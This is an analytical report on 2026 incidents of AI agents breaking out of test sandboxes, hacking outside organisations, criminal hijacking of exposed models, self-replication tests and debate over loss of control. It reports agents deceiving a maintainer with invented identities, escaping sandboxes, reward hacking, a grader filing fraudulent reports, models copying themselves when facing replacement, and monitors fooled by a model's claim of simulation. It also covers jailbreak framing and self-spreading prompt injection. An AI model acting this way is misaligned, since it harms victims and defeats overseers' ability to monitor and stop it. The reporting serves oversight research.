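In Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026), security experts blamed preventable weaknesses in test environments that people had built. Anthropic agrees that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, though, as with OpenAI's agents, isolation would not have changed the models' behaviour.

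### Google and Meta

Google has confirmed that its Gemini models hacked three companies earlier in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. The article gives no dates or names, so it is unclear from this account how long those companies waited to be told. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) groups together disclosures by Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and British researchers that models taking hacking tests left the test environment and tried to cheat. It doesn't separate the companies, so it is weak evidence that Meta's model broke into anyone's network. The Google and Meta cases still make it harder to attribute the problem to one company's methods.

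### The AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published enough detail about one of its tests for readers to calculate how often agents overstepped. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for an agent to break into. It tested seven models on them in a total of 122 runs. It deliberately gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and it switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking requests.

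In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

In the most serious sequence of actions, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several people and used these false identities to pressure a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm but says that several cases came close to causing it, and that avoiding it depended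 on people being alert.

One agent also left public messages on GitHub that offered to collaborate and explained how to reuse accounts it had created. Later agents on the same challenge found and used them. On the day AISI published its findings, a second testing organisation reported similar attempts by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

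The 8% rate does not apply to ordinary use. People rarely ask a chatbot or coding agent to break into a network, and AISI had turned off the classifiers that those products use. Some of AISI's prompts also contained an error that led agents to believe the task had no solution within its rules. AISI notes that this only partly explains the behavior, because some agents overstepped even when they had the instructions they needed. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it had not thought this necessary with models trained to behave well.

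Even for this kind of test, the 8% rate is uncertain. If the 122 runs had been independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 14%. But some agents built on what earlier ones had left behind, so the runs were not independent, and most of the actions came from a single line of activity. The rate also depends on the mix of models. Without Mythos 5, it would have been 1 run in 79, or 1.3%.

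People run agents far more often than AISI runs tests, so unauthorized actions could still occur regularly in ordinary use even if the rate were thousands of times lower than in the tests.

### How often agents try to escape

Other tests give rates that differ from AISI's by a factor of thousands, depending on the situation and on what counts:

| Test | What counts | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
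| Mythos 5 in a simulated hacking test with no permitted solution | Severely harmful action | About 80% |
| Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in simulated tests based on real incidents | Similar behaviour | About 30% |
| AISI's seven models | Unsanctioned action on the live internet | 8% |
| Opus 5.5 in two adversarial tests | Attempt to escape or tamper with a sandbox | 1.5% |
| Anthropic's past hacking tests, first search | Unauthorized access to a real organisation | 0.004% |

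The 1.5% comes from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, which it released in September. Anthropic ran these tests without safeguards and designed the tasks so that the agent could complete them only by leaving the sandbox. Ordinary tasks rarely give an agent such a strong reason to leave. Anthropic says that every attempt was minor and that the model reported each one.

The lowest figure is six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. This isn't reassuring, because the total includes every run in which Claude could have had internet access. If the connection was open in only a small fraction of them, the rate in those runs was much higher.

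In Anthropic's own comparisons, the newer Opus 5.5 tried to get around boundaries about 85% less often than Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1. But Anthropic is cautious about its simulated tests, because the models took harmful actions there only after stating, correctly, that the environment was a simulation. A model that behaves badly in a simulation might behave better on the real internet, or it might reason that the real internet is also a simulation, as Mythos 5 did.

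### Tens of thousands of incidents

In late September, Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating "tens of thousands" of incidents. The figure is much larger than any developer has published and comes from unnamed sources.

The count covers actions by advanced models that outside evaluators would consider problematic. According to A News, these include getting around safeguards, creating message boards, escaping sandboxes and hijacking websites. The count includes both failed and successful attempts. Some happened in real use, and others in tests where staff deliberately tried to make models misbehave. Most of the incidents have caused no known harm.

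Accounts of the report differ on how many of the cases came from real use. A News refers to "real world applications", while Tom's Hardware refers to "real-world evaluations", which would still be tests. Readers can't judge the risk to the public from the total without knowing how many cases came from customers' agents.

Tens of thousands of escape attempts could come from a small share of test runs, many of them designed to provoke this behaviour. If agents tried to escape in 1.5% of runs, 100,000 runs would contain 1,500 attempts, and about 670,000 runs would contain 10,000. The Free Press Journal notes that AI companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more. Few of those tests are as adversarial as the ones behind the 1.5%, so these figures are not an estimate of how many escapes there have been.

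The total also depends on what is counted. AISI's test can be counted as one security incident, 10 runs or 19 actions. The Hugging Face intrusion can be counted as one incident, about 700 agents or about 17,600 actions, so a count of actions would be close to tens of thousands from that case alone.

The smaller published counts differ for similar reasons. OpenAI's reporting page listed 19 incidents in mid-October. In November, California's attorney general cited at least 80, of which only 27 were public, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026). OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, but one incident can affect several organisations. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, had 44 entries in June,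 25 of which involved both overstepping and deception. None of these counts can be converted into a rate, because they were published without the number of runs.

The Axios report is credible evidence that companies have a very large backlog of suspicious records to review, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said the company's review is going more slowly than he would like. But the report is poor evidence that tens of thousands of serious events occurred.

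### How developers find incidents

Anthropic found its first three incidents only because OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 led it to look. It began searching old records on July 23 and had found all three by the next day. It could at first reach only two of the victims, and neither had noticed anything. If OpenAI's agents had been less conspicuous, these break-ins might still be unknown.

In the first search, an AI agent went through 141,006 transcripts of individual runs. SecurityWeek reported that the search missed a batch of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic came across the batch in August while collecting material for METR and found the January incident involving Opus 4.6 in it.

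Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

This is good evidence that Anthropic has no more cases that resemble the four, though Claude was again the reviewer. Anthropic already knew what the known cases looked like when it designed the search, so finding them again is a weaker check than it seems. An incident that left no obvious sign of internet access would not have reached the second stage.

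A model's own reasoning can also mislead an automated reviewer. In Anthropic's tests, new monitors that read chains of thought caught the other incidents but would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because Claude's claim to be in a simulation led them to treat its actions as having no real consequences. Monitors that block actions as they happen did better, reliably catching this kind of behaviour.

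Automated graders have the same weakness in training. In OpenAI's hospital data case, another AI model checked the answers, marked some right and some wrong, and did not consistently flag that the agent had bypassed a block. Rewarding such answers can lead to more reward hacking. In an incident on October 6, the checking model tried to upload fraudulent reports about an evaluation's results.

AISI discovered its incident more quickly, but partly by luck. Its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and stopped all the runs within an hour. The agent was using Tor to get past restrictions on GitHub. AISI had no system for monitoring the test itself, and an agent that used an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer. Ollie Whitehouse of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said that "relying on detection alone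 after the fact of an incident will not be enough" (quoted in Muncaster, 2026, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*).

Known cases are therefore a minimum, since they come mostly from companies and institutes that searched their records and chose to publish.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI has paused training more than once. In August, it announced a two-week pause and new safeguards, including more use of AI models to monitor other models in training. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company called these safeguards "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". OpenAI had also found that an unreleased model, Astra, posed a "critical" cybersecurity risk, a level at which its policy required a pause.

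The second pause followed the September 20 training run. On September 25, OpenAI said it was suspending training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had more safeguards. It resumed on October 1 but did not announce this until October 23, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

OpenAI says this pause lasted 11 days, while California says in its complaint that it lasted five. The counts seem to differ because OpenAI starts from September 20, when the incident happened, and California from September 25, when OpenAI announced the wider suspension. If OpenAI stopped only the affected run at first, the shorter count is closer to how long all the work was suspended.

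During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws and configuration mistakes, which OpenAI then fixed. One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web's software uses. OpenAI also blocked internet access from the environments and improved its shutdown systems.

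According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI found no route to the internet that agents "could trivially exploit while concealing their activity" from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit, and the agents at Hugging Face were persistent. In a separate pilot review, METR and Redwood Research had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

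### Reporting rules and outside access

AI companies have no common standard for when to disclose that an agent acted without authorization. OpenAI said in September that it was "past time for us to define standards", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. Its framework now covers its own incidents. Anthropic is setting up a regular process with criteria for what it reports and when. If each company writes its own criteria, their incident totals will not be comparable, and the company that discloses incidents most readily may look the most dangerous.

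Existing reporting rules do not clearly cover some of these incidents. The European Union's code of practice, which OpenAI signed, sets reporting deadlines for security breaches and serious harm. Agents leaving notes on a wiki do not clearly fall under either. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an earlier agreement among AI developers that covers flaws in models, unauthorized access to models and dangerous capabilities. In most of the 2026 cases, the model itself gained unauthorized access, which none of those categories clearly describes.

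On October 16, three US government bodies, including the National Security Agency and CISA, published ten voluntary practices for handling such incidents. The Vanguard USA reports that they cover significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits an operator has set on a task or on human oversight. This definition fits the September 20 run well but fits Anthropic's cases less clearly, because the prompts in those cases had not stated which systems were in scope. The agencies also recommend testing controls before relying on them and sending any network access agents need through a monitored gateway, which addresses the kinds of failure at OpenAI and AISI.

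A bill in the US Senate, S. 5601, would require the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers to report some security incidents within 72 hours. It has not become law, and it would apply only to incidents that posed an acute risk to national security. The wiki messages and the cryptocurrency purchase probably would not qualify.

California instead sued OpenAI on November 16. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the company created a public nuisance by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. He says it answered his request for information with a 14-page letter about facts it had already disclosed and did not hand over the documents he wanted. OpenAI replied that it had investigated openly and notified those affected, and that every major AI developer has the same problem. No court has tested the allegations. The case could produce the most complete public record so far, because the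 court can order OpenAI to hand over documents.

Outside researchers are also getting more access. Anthropic has agreed to an initial eight-week investigation by METR, which can examine transcripts from outside the periods of the incidents and speak to staff who are free to share confidential information. In November, OpenAI announced a pilot that gives METR, Apollo Research and two other organisations access to experimental models, training data and monitoring systems, according to Inc. Russia. Apollo will look for signs of sabotage, but only in models and training periods agreed in advance. It would need OpenAI's permission to examine any other training run it found suspicious, and OpenAI can withhold material to protect security or trade secrets.

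## Malicious agents that take over other AI systems

Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, criminals build agents to attack others, and some run them on strangers' AI models. In October 2026, the security company Symantec described an agent with a setting its operators called "Skynet" mode, the name of the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films. The operators designed the agent to scan the internet for targets, steal data and install cryptocurrency-mining software, taking up to 100,000 steps without a person's approval. Symantec captured the agent's instructions but did not see it compromise any system.

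### Instructions sent to a decoy

Symantec found the agent through a honeypot, a decoy that imitates an unprotected AI service so that researchers can study whoever tries to use it. Such a decoy doesn't need a real model. Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* describes one that ran on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer the size of a bank card. It imitated a powerful AI server and replied with the most relevant of 500 saved answers.

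Skynet's harness sent its requests to AI models that other people had left open, whereas an agent's harness normally uses a model that the agent's owner runs or pays for. The hijacked model was supposed to plan the attack and choose the tool calls, while the operators' own programs carried them out, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*. In summer 2026, Skynet's operators mistook Symantec's decoy for a working model and sent it their complete instructions, as Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) reports.

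The operators supplied about 74 tool descriptions for tasks such as finding targets, breaking into websites, copying exposed databases and controlling a network of hijacked computers. They added a jailbreak, which is text written to make a model ignore its safety training. The text presented stealing passwords as ordinary programming work and any refusal as a betrayal. Skynet mode was a standing order to run tools without asking and to keep finding, infecting and reinfecting targets.

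From then on, the model was supposed to choose targets and respond to results by itself. The decoy recorded the instructions but ran no tools, so none of this happened there. A day later, a second request arrived from a different address with a disguised script that would have installed mining software and erased logs, but the decoy did not run it either. The agent may have found the decoy unaided, but an ordinary scanning program could also have found it, so Symantec's evidence is mostly about what the operators wanted the agent to do.

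Other attackers had already used strangers' models in this way. Zenity Labs' *Bring your own agent* reports that in March someone connected to an exposed model server and sent it descriptions of 150 hacking tools. Another operator directed a hijacked model at a French auction site and told it not to ask for permission, according to Infobae's *Ciberdelincuentes crearon un agente de IA que secuestra servidores para atacar* (2026). In June, the security company Sysdig saw an attacker use exposed models as the "brain" of an automated hacking tool.

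### Who pays for a hijacked model

Security companies call the theft of access to a language model "LLMjacking". It lets attackers run agents at the victim's expense. If the victim runs the model on their own server, they lose processing time and electricity. If the attacker uses a stolen key to a commercial model, the provider bills the key's owner. For example, an agent that makes one five-cent call per step would run up a $5,000 bill over 100,000 steps. Stolen access also makes the attackers harder to trace, and a provider that notices the abuse can close only the victim's account.

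Punto Informatico's *Agente Skynet installa cryptominer e ruba credenziali* identifies a second group of victims, the owners of servers that the Skynet agent would steal from and use to mine cryptocurrency. One company could be in both groups. Darktrace's *When AI infrastructure becomes part of the attack surface* describes apparent cryptomining in June on a cloud server that seemed to connect its owner to AI models. Nothing links that case to Skynet.

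Google's security researchers handled several cases of LLMjacking in 2026. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that fraudulent charges sometimes passed $100,000 in a day and, in the worst cases, reached $1 million before anyone stopped the abuse. In another case, hijacked computers used leaked credentials to make millions of model calls in about 24 hours, until someone revoked the credentials.

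Attackers can also buy stolen access to AI models. Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes a chain in which one group finds exposed AI systems, a second tests them and a third resells access to more than 30 model providers at a discount. A buyer can therefore run an agent on one of these models without knowing how to steal access.

Exposed models are easy to find. SentinelLabs and Censys counted 175,000 publicly reachable servers in 130 countries running Ollama, a popular program for hosting models. About half could take actions as well as produce text. Infobae reports that Ollama does not require a password on its default connection, and owners who put it online often don't add one. As with exposed copies of OpenClaw, this is a count of systems attackers could reach, not of systems they have used.

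### What Symantec's numbers measure

The operators set the 100,000-step limit in their instructions. An agent could reach it only if the hijacked model kept cooperating, its owner didn't notice and the run didn't get stuck. Even then, most of the steps might be failed attempts, since checking a server and finding nothing also counts as a step.

The decoy received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, but the published accounts attribute only two requests to the Skynet campaign. Most senders were looking for exposed models, trying stolen keys or searching for configuration files. The total is better evidence that many people are looking for unprotected AI systems than it is of the Skynet campaign, and other decoys confirm this wider activity. SecurityWeek's *LLMs in Attacker Crosshairs, Warns Threat Intel Firm* reports over 91,000 attack sessions on one company's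 decoys between October 2025 and January 2026. One session can contain many requests, so nobody can tell from the two figures whether attacks are increasing.

Symantec gives no figures for models hijacked, servers infected or people involved. According to iXBT Live, a Russian technology site, The Register reported that the researchers have no evidence of the tool being used in real large-scale attacks. The instructions were for borrowing other people's models, not recruiting agents, and there is no confirmed case of the campaign borrowing any. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet*, nevertheless describes the agent as "recruiting other agents for a cryptomining operation".

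### Attacks in which agents did most of the work

A ransomware attack in June 2026 is better evidence of what such agents can do, because it had a real victim. Ransomware encrypts data so that the attacker can demand payment for the key. Sysdig documented the attack and named its operator JADEPUFFER. It believes this was the first ransomware operation that an AI agent ran from start to finish.

According to O'Reilly, a person still had to set up the servers that controlled the attack and supply administrator credentials from an earlier breach. The attack exploited a flaw that the victim could have patched more than a year earlier. The agent then searched the first server for passwords and keys, moved to a production database, encrypted 1,342 configuration records and deleted the originals. When one login failed, the agent found the cause and a solution in 31 seconds.

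The agent also made mistakes that a competent criminal would have caught. Spider's Web's *Właśnie zobaczyłem narodziny Skynetu. Przerażające, jak szybko pękła ta granica* (2026) reports that the agent never saved the encryption key, so paying the ransom would not have recovered the data. The payment address in the ransom note was an example from public documentation that the model apparently reproduced from its training data. The attack was very unlikely to make money, but the victim still lost its records.

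Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 uncovered a less successful operation, in which a Chinese hacker sent instructions over Telegram to an agent that ran mainly on the DeepSeek model. The agent chose targets, downloaded attack code and tried it without further help. Help Net Security's *Chinese hacker used DeepSeek to launch autonomous cyberattacks on vulnerable servers* (2026) reports that every autonomous attack failed, while three of the hacker's manual attacks succeeded.

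This is weak evidence that the agent was worse at hacking than its owner. The manual attacks covered more than 460 systems, and fewer than 1% worked. In one session, the agent looked at 84 servers, found one that might be vulnerable and failed to get in. At the manual success rate, a person would probably have failed on those 84 as well. The agent's advantage was speed. Unit 42 estimates that it did hundreds of hours of target analysis in minutes.

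In November, Google reported that attackers had for the first time found and exploited flaws with "no human in the loop", in the words of a Help Net Security headline. The evidence came from a server that an attacker had left exposed. Software on it compared web applications before and after a security update, identified what the update had fixed, then wrote an attack and ran it against sites that had not yet updated. A person had built the system and given it access to several models. The server also held stolen data, though the attacker may have obtained that data with other hacking tools stored there.

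On November 13, the FBI warned that attackers had been using ARTEX, an open-source hacking agent, against organisations in finance, government, health care and energy since at least August. Google says such tools are fast but leave many traces, which makes them easier to detect. It expects them to become stealthier.

### The steps of self-replication

Published accounts of Skynet describe it spreading mining software, not copies of itself. An agent that self-replicates has to do several things that a mining program does not:

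| Step | What it involves | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain computing power | Break into, rent or borrow a computer that can run a model | Agents have broken into weakly protected test machines that researchers chose |
| Install a model | Copy the model and harness, then start them | Agents have done this in tests, sometimes in most runs |
| Keep it running | Survive restarts and avoid detection or removal | Researchers have mostly tested parts of this separately |
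| Pay for it | Earn money, or go on using stolen computers and accounts | Criminals already use stolen accounts, but owners can cut them off |

The UK AI Security Institute found that models' success rate on component tasks of self-replication rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. It cautioned that success in controlled tests does not mean models could replicate themselves in the real world. One reason is that an agent has to complete every step in the same attempt. An agent with an independent 60% chance at each of the four steps would complete all four only about 13% of the time.

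Scoring can also overstate a model's ability, as in RepliBench, a set of tests by the institute's researchers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more than half the time on 15 of 20 groups of tasks, but the researchers counted a pass if any of ten attempts succeeded. By that measure, a model that succeeds in only 7% of independent attempts would pass more than half the time. Ten attempts may be realistic for an agent that can retry unnoticed, but not for one whose first failure sets off an alarm.

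### Palisade's test from 2026

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at Palisade Research tested the first two steps together. They told an agent to break into a second computer and set up a working copy there. Without a person approving its commands, the agent had to find the flaw in a website, obtain a login, transfer a model and harness, start the model and get a reply from it.

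| Model running the agent | Model it installed | Success when it did not refuse | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 33% (16 of 48) | 27% (16 of 59) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Itself | 19% (9 of 47) | 7% (9 of 124) |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen | 6% (2 of 36) | 6% (2 of 36) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen | 81% (29 of 36) | 73% (29 of 40) |
| GPT-5 | Qwen | 0% (0 of 47) | 0% (0 of 50) |
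| GPT-5.4 | Qwen | 33% (12 of 36) | 15% (12 of 82) |

Claude and GPT agents cannot copy their own models, so they installed a Qwen model, which anyone can download. The widely reported 81% rate is therefore not self-replication in the strict sense, although the Qwen agents did copy themselves. The published rates also exclude runs in which the model refused. That makes sense for measuring ability, but refusals would matter if someone tried to use these models to spread an agent.

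Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, did much better than Opus 4, released in May 2025, against the same simple target. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so these results probably understate what the best agents can now do against such a target.

The researchers also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on a computer in Canada. It broke into computers in the United States, Finland and India in turn, with each new copy attacking the next computer. The researchers stopped the chain after 2 hours and 41 minutes. This demonstration doesn't show how often such chains succeed. In separate tests with the larger Qwen model, only 9% of runs succeeded at the second hop and 6% at the third.

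For copies to multiply, each must produce more than one new copy on average before someone removes it. At a success rate of 33%, a copy would need to attack more than three suitable computers, and at 6% it would need to attack about 17. Suitable computers are hard to find because they must be both vulnerable and powerful enough to run the model. The researchers supplied computers with data-centre graphics processors, told the agent which one to attack, and gave each computer a single easily exploited flaw and no additional defences.

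Palisade's online simulator leaves out this difficulty by assuming an unlimited supply of targets. It produced 13,000 simulated copies in twelve hours. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that the researchers call this figure an upper limit.

The test also does not measure whether an agent would try to replicate without instructions. Air and colleagues cite two earlier experiments that did. In one, more than half of the models tried to replicate when they were under operational pressure and had access to a group of computers. In the other, models sometimes tried to copy themselves to an outside server after learning that their developers planned to replace them. Both experiments used artificial situations. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had real access, but neither investigation of the break-in describes them trying to replicate without being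 told to.

Companies also give replication less weight in their safety policies than they once did. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic no longer includes it among the abilities that trigger a higher level of safeguards, and that OpenAI has moved it to a research category that does not delay a model's release.

### Copying instructions and copying weights

An agent's abilities come mainly from its model, which consists of numbers called weights that are set during training. Qwen3.6-27B has about 27 billion weights, which take up about 54 gigabytes at two bytes each. The model needs a powerful graphics processor to run at a useful speed. Its weights are public, so in some runs the agent downloaded them from Hugging Face instead of copying them from its own computer. For an open model like this, the main obstacle to running another copy is finding the right hardware.

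Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their best models private. An agent that uses Claude through the internet receives only Claude's text output. To copy and run the model, the agent would have to break into the systems where Anthropic or one of its cloud providers stores the weights, move a very large file out unnoticed, and find enough specialised hardware.

The agent's instructions are much easier to copy than the model's weights. The operator who attacked the French auction site sent a message of 140,000 characters (about 140 kilobytes), nearly 400,000 times smaller than Qwen3.6-27B's weights. An agent could place its instructions, a small harness and a stolen key on almost any computer while the model kept running elsewhere. Many AI services accept requests in the same format, so the copy could switch to another exposed model if it lost access to the first.

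A copy that includes the model's weights keeps working until someone removes it from the computer it runs on. A copy of only the instructions, such as an OpenClaw agent that uses a commercial model, stops working if it loses access to its model and cannot find a replacement. The replacement may also be less capable. In Palisade's test, similar instructions led to a working copy in 81% of runs with Opus 4.6 and in none with GPT-5.

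Instructions can even spread without their own harness, by moving between applications that already have a model. For example, a malicious email could tell an AI assistant to include the same text in every reply it writes, so that the recipients' assistants read it too. Researchers demonstrated a self-spreading prompt like this in 2024. Schneier on Security's *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) argues that such attacks are a new class of malware, with familiar stages such as gaining access, persisting and moving to other systems. This can happen even if every model stays on its developer's servers.

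## What the cases imply for loss of control

In the cases detailed enough to compare, people could stop the agents once they knew what the agents were doing. Finding out took between 15 minutes and about seven months.

| Case | Who granted access | What the agent could reach | Who noticed first | How long that took | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit's coding agent, July 2025 | Its user | A company's live database | The user | Not reported | It had finished, and a rollback restored the data |
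| Customers' agents at US banks, autumn 2026 | Customers who shared passwords | Whatever the customer could do online | The banks | Not reported | Banks blocked the logins |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, July 2026 | Nobody | 41 servers, private code and data | Hugging Face | Up to two days | Hugging Face cut off access, and OpenAI later shut down the test |
| Anthropic's hacking tests, from January 2026 | Nobody on purpose (a connection was open by mistake) | Systems of at least four outside parties | Anthropic, in old records | Up to about seven months | The runs had already ended |
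| AISI's hacking test, July 2026 | AISI, so that agents could download tools | The live internet, including an open-source project | AISI's security team | Up to about three days | AISI stopped every run |
| OpenAI's training run, September 2026 | OpenAI, through filters | A chatbot outside the company | OpenAI's monitoring | 15 minutes | Engineers, after about two and a half hours |
| The "Skynet" agent, summer 2026 | Its operators, using strangers' models | Unknown | Symantec | Unknown | Nothing, as far as anyone has reported |

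These are only the cases that somebody noticed. There might be no record of an agent that escaped permanently, or of one that an OpenClaw owner forgot. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how people stop agents they know about than of how many agents run unnoticed.

Most of the delay was in detection. OpenAI noticed unusual activity on July 19 and started stopping test runs the same day, according to International Business Times UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. Its agents had begun running commands on Hugging Face's servers eight days earlier. In the September training run, detection was quick, but the automatic shutdown failed.

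The cases also differ in who could withdraw access. Lemkin and the bank customers had granted it themselves, so they could have withdrawn it by changing a permission or a password. Hugging Face had granted none, so it had to find every way in that the agents had made. In three of the tests, the developer or tester meant to allow some access, for software packages, hacking tools or searches, but the agents went well beyond it.

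No published account describes an agent that kept running after people found it and shut down the computers it ran on, so none of these cases meets the stricter definitions of loss of control. The European Union's broader definition covers losing the ability to reliably shut down a model, and the September training run arguably met it for two and a half hours.

Cases like these could still be early steps toward loss of control. Agents could leave their developer's computers and keep running elsewhere, a flaw in one model could make many copies fail together, or institutions could come to depend on agents that they can no longer check or remove. A step on any of these routes counts as observed if it has affected real systems, even if the agent started out in a test. It counts as seen only in tests if researchers set up both the agent and its target.

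### Agents that keep running elsewhere

An agent in a sandbox would first have to get out. The other four steps below match the abilities that UK AISI measured in RepliBench. Nobody has reported an agent that completed all five:

| Step | Status | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Get out of the sandbox | Observed | OpenAI's agents reached the internet in July |
| Obtain the model's weights | Only in tests, and only for open models | Qwen agents copied their own weights in Palisade's test |
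| Start a copy on a new computer | Only in tests | The same test |
| Obtain money or computing power | Observed, but not for running copies | An OpenAI agent spent money from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet |
| Keep running when people try to remove it | Not observed | In July, OpenAI's agents regained access with keys that earlier agents had left behind |

For the most capable models, the main obstacle is obtaining the private weights. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) recommend that governments strengthen the security that protects weights. This would also help against human thieves, who could otherwise steal the weights and make them available to an agent.

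An agent that stayed inside its developer's systems would not need to take the weights anywhere, because those systems already hold the weights and the processors to run them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses this possibility. METR uses the term "rogue deployment" for a set of agents that run autonomously without people's knowledge or permission.

METR's assessment covers agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between February 16 and March 16. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, the models' chains of thought and non-public information about monitoring. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but did not have the means to make those deployments highly robust against security and monitoring.

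Means, motive and opportunity are close to the three conditions that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives for active loss of control. In February, that report found no immediate risk of loss of control. This is consistent with the judgement about rogue deployments, because a small one that people can find and remove would not amount to loss of control.

The events of July fit METR's assessment. OpenAI's agents attacked another company for days before OpenAI noticed, but OpenAI could shut them down once it started looking. The agents were not quite a rogue deployment in METR's sense, since OpenAI had launched them itself.

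METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and it tentatively planned a second assessment for late 2026. Its March finding is therefore poor evidence about the models companies use now. The companies could also remove non-public information or leave the exercise without METR disclosing it. METR held back some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. If these conditions affected the published report, they probably made it milder.

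AI companies are building kill switches for systems that get out of control, but Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that researchers don't yet know whether people can stop a system designed to evade them. The failed shutdown in September is a bad sign because nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the agent was trying to avoid being shut down.

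### Amodei's warning

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that the AI industry should slow down. That day, *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (Franzen, 2026) reported his warning that a swarm of agents like those behind the Hugging Face attack might be able to take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. The swarm would use a "persistent botnet", a network of hijacked computers under common control that survives attempts to remove it. Amodei put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

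The headlines left out some of Amodei's qualifications. In the passages quoted in Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*, he calls this a worry, and it concerns a swarm that is more capable than the one in July and similarly misaligned. His window of 6 to 12 months runs from mid-March to mid-September 2027, so it is too early to know whether he is right.

Amodei gave few details of how a takeover would work. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) notes that Amodei seems to have extrapolated from the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI had switched off the agents' safety classifiers. Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security company Expel, calls the idea of a malicious swarm "far-fetched". Numa Dhamani, head of machine learning at the security company iVerify, considers a takeover of the whole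 internet nearly impossible and very expensive. She thinks it is more useful to ask what "take over" means in practice.

The warning is hard to believe if it means control of every network. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, points out in CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?* that the internet connects billions of devices through millions of routers, made by different manufacturers and running different operating systems. The internet has no central switch, and its designers built it to survive the loss of any part.

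A swarm could do enormous damage without controlling everything. Rahul Madduluri, a co-founder of the security company Doppel, told Sabin that agents would only need to compromise a few widely used software providers to have a global effect. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who doubts that agents could paralyse the internet, told CBS News that they might cut off one region by hacking a power station or using an authorised person's credentials to shut it down.

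Stix and colleagues' threshold for loss of control is about $1.4 billion in damage. A swarm that did $2 billion in damage, or 1% of $200 billion, would exceed that threshold even if it didn't take over the internet. But such a swarm might not be hard to stop, and "persistent" is the part of Amodei's warning with the least evidence.

### How much computing power a swarm needs

Many of the objections to Amodei concern computing power. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told Sabin that an ordinary botnet costs its operators little because it uses other people's devices, while a swarm of AI agents also needs models. Lee calls this need "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". Companies can monitor commercial models and cut off access to them. Attackers who use open models avoid that control but have to pay for computing power.

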